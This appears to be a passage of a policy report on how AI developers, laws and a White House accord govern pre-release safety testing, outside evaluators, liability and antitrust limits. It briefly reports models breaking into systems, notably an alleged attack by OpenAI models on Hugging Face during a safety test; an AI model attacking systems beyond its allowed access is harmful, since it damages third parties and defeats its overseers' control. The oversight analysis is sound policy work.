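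(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>.

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and needs no panel of judges, but comparing it across developers requires care because their models may split text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models each give the same passage a total probability of 2<sup>−400</sup>. The one that splits the passage into 200 tokens has a perplexity of 4, while the one that splits it into 250 has a perplexity of about 3.03, although it predicts the passage no better. Measuring per character instead of per token removes this difference.

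Kaplan replied on December 4 in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. This is a serious problem for a limit meant to reduce competitive pressure, because a developer could keep improving a model through post-training and longer reasoning while its perplexity barely changed. Customers pay for finished work, so companies would still compete to sell stronger models.

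On September 29, 2026, rival developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. The two-page text asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

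- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it breaks into systems it shouldn't
- an internal team that checks that these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. The Accord calls for an outside check but doesn't specify how long the check should last or what result would stop a release. Because the auditors report to a company's own board,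 a rival might never learn of a breach.

| Proposal | Does it remove the gain from releasing first? | How would rivals learn of a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | No | From the evaluators' reports |
| Amodei's agreement among developers | Yes, among those that join, if it covers release dates | From embedded evaluators |
| Wait before internal use | No, but it shrinks the head start that a stronger internal model gives | Only from people with access to internal records |
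| OpenAI's capability limits | Partly, until the limit rises | From a shared measure, if developers report unreleased models honestly |
| White House Accord | No | Possibly not at all |

### Evaluators who stay inside the company

Most of these plans include embedded evaluators, and two developers have begun to admit them. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported Anthropic's commitment in September. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

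OpenAI spreads the work more widely, among Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each examines an agreed part of the company's work and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Apollo complained that its part was too narrow, which shows why it matters who decides the scope. A permanent team with broad access can follow a problem from one project to another, but a team with a fixed assignment may have to stop when the problem leads outside it.

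Evaluators with permanent access already have accounts, know the company's tools and have tested the previous model, so they don't have to spend the first days of a one-week testing window on setup. They can also study how a model is changing during training and prepare tests for the abilities it seems to be gaining.

Embedded evaluators can assess a model's knowledge, its training and the company's procedures before the last weeks leading up to release, but much of their work on safeguards still has to wait for the final version. If the developer changes the model's refusals three days before release, even an evaluator who has been embedded for a year has only three days to test the change.

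Anthropic likens its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but the evaluators have less power. A bank examiner represents an agency that can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank can't remove the examiner. METR's staff can investigate and publish their findings, but they work inside Anthropic at its invitation. Their reports could still hurt a developer that released a model against their advice, especially one with shareholders and large business customers.

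### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk", to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

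The code of practice is a voluntary way of showing compliance. Developers that sign it agree usually to bring in outside evaluators, and to proceed only if they judge a model's systemic risks acceptable under criteria they write themselves. The code's figure of 20 business days is a guideline rather than a minimum for every release.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding year, or €15 million if that is more. For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $138 million, less than the company earned in an average day of the third quarter of 2026. A fine based on last year's sales may do little to deter a company growing this fast. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, which is a much greater threat to a company that sells access to its models.

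California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a summary of its risk assessments when it deploys a new frontier model, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law sets no minimum testing time or safety level for models. A company must carry out any test it promises in its framework, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law therefore allows a competitor clause.

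The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter, so the law probably affects a large company mainly through publicity and the risk of being caught in a false statement.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days in most cases. Amodei counts both laws, along with SB 315 in Illinois, as transparency legislation. In June 2026 he argued that such legislation was no longer enough to address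 the risks, and that frontier models should have to pass technical tests as aircraft do.

No federal law requires testing before release. An executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, relies on the government working "collaboratively with the private sector" to protect computer systems, in the words of EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The White House (2026) also proposed a National Policy Framework for AI, which was still a proposal in July.

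| Measure | Test | Minimum time | Required result | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk | No | Developer must assess and reduce risks | To the regulator |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Yes, usually with outsiders | 20 business days as a guide | Risks acceptable by the developer's own criteria | Report to the regulator |
| California's SB 53 | Those in the developer's framework | No | No | Yes, to the public |
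| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Those in the developer's framework | No | No | Yes, to the public |
| Federal executive order and proposed framework | No | No | No | No general duty |

Congress may fill the gap, since Democrats take control of both houses in January. One dispute will be over preemption, in which a federal law prevents states from making their own. Lotz quotes Amodei saying a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". Mowshowitz agrees for frontier models but would accept national rules on matters such as labelling AI-generated content. A weak federal law that replaced the state ones could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

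### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts can also change a developer's incentives after an incident. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its models' July attack on Hugging Face. The *Los Angeles Times* reports that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case has not gone to trial, so this is still an allegation.

A large judgment in the suit would make it more expensive to skip tests, though the suit doesn't require any. In the earlier example, a developer skips four weeks of testing that would cost it $200 million, because a 5% chance of finding the fault is worth only $50 million to it. If courts made it pay $4 billion of the $9 billion that the fault would cost other people, the tests would be worth $250 million to it, and it would run them even without a promise from its rival.

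Liability works only if victims can prove what caused the harm and the developer can pay. It may fail for the worst disasters, which could cost more than any company owns. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with a safety law. Mowshowitz also calls liability vital but insufficient.

The harm in California's case came from a safety test. A developer that fears similar suits might improve how it isolates its tests, but it might also avoid the most realistic ones and so learn less about its model before selling it.

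### Cost, foreign rivals and antitrust law

Mandatory testing would cost money and delay releases. If OpenAI had been required to leave a full 20 business days between releases, the five sets of models it documented in 75 days this autumn would have taken at least 112 days. It could shorten that by testing several models at once or combining minor updates. Mandatory testing would be harder for a small developer, because a $5 million testing programme adds 1% to the cost of a model that cost $500 million to train, but 50% to that of a $10 million model. California reduces this problem by reserving its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

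Delay also harms people whom a better model would have helped. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure was found a few years later. This argument against delay is strongest for models used in medical research. A rule could let scientists use such a model under supervision while testers finish their work.

A more common objection is that American rules would let China take the lead. A rule that left out strong foreign competitors could keep much of the pressure in place. If Chinese models are about three months behind, four weeks of required testing would use up almost a third of the lead. But a government can apply a testing rule to every model sold in its market, wherever the developer is based, as the EU does. Open-weight models are harder to cover, because customers can download and run them without going through a seller.

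Mowshowitz thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China down. He and Amodei both support bills to tighten controls on advanced chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei all year on China and open-source AI. Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so each company has a commercial interest in its chief executive's position.

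Antitrust law may be the hardest obstacle to an agreement between companies. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to delay better products looks much like one. A safety motive may not excuse such a promise. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

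The suspicion is reasonable here too, because developers that all waited would save on training, keep selling their existing models and face less pressure to cut prices, whether or not they used the time for safety tests. Agreeing on how to test a model is legally safer than agreeing on when to sell it, which may be why the Accord's signatories promised to meet about standards but didn't mention release dates. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A law that imposed the same testing period on every developer would avoid the problem, since companies wouldn't have to agree on anything with each other to comply.
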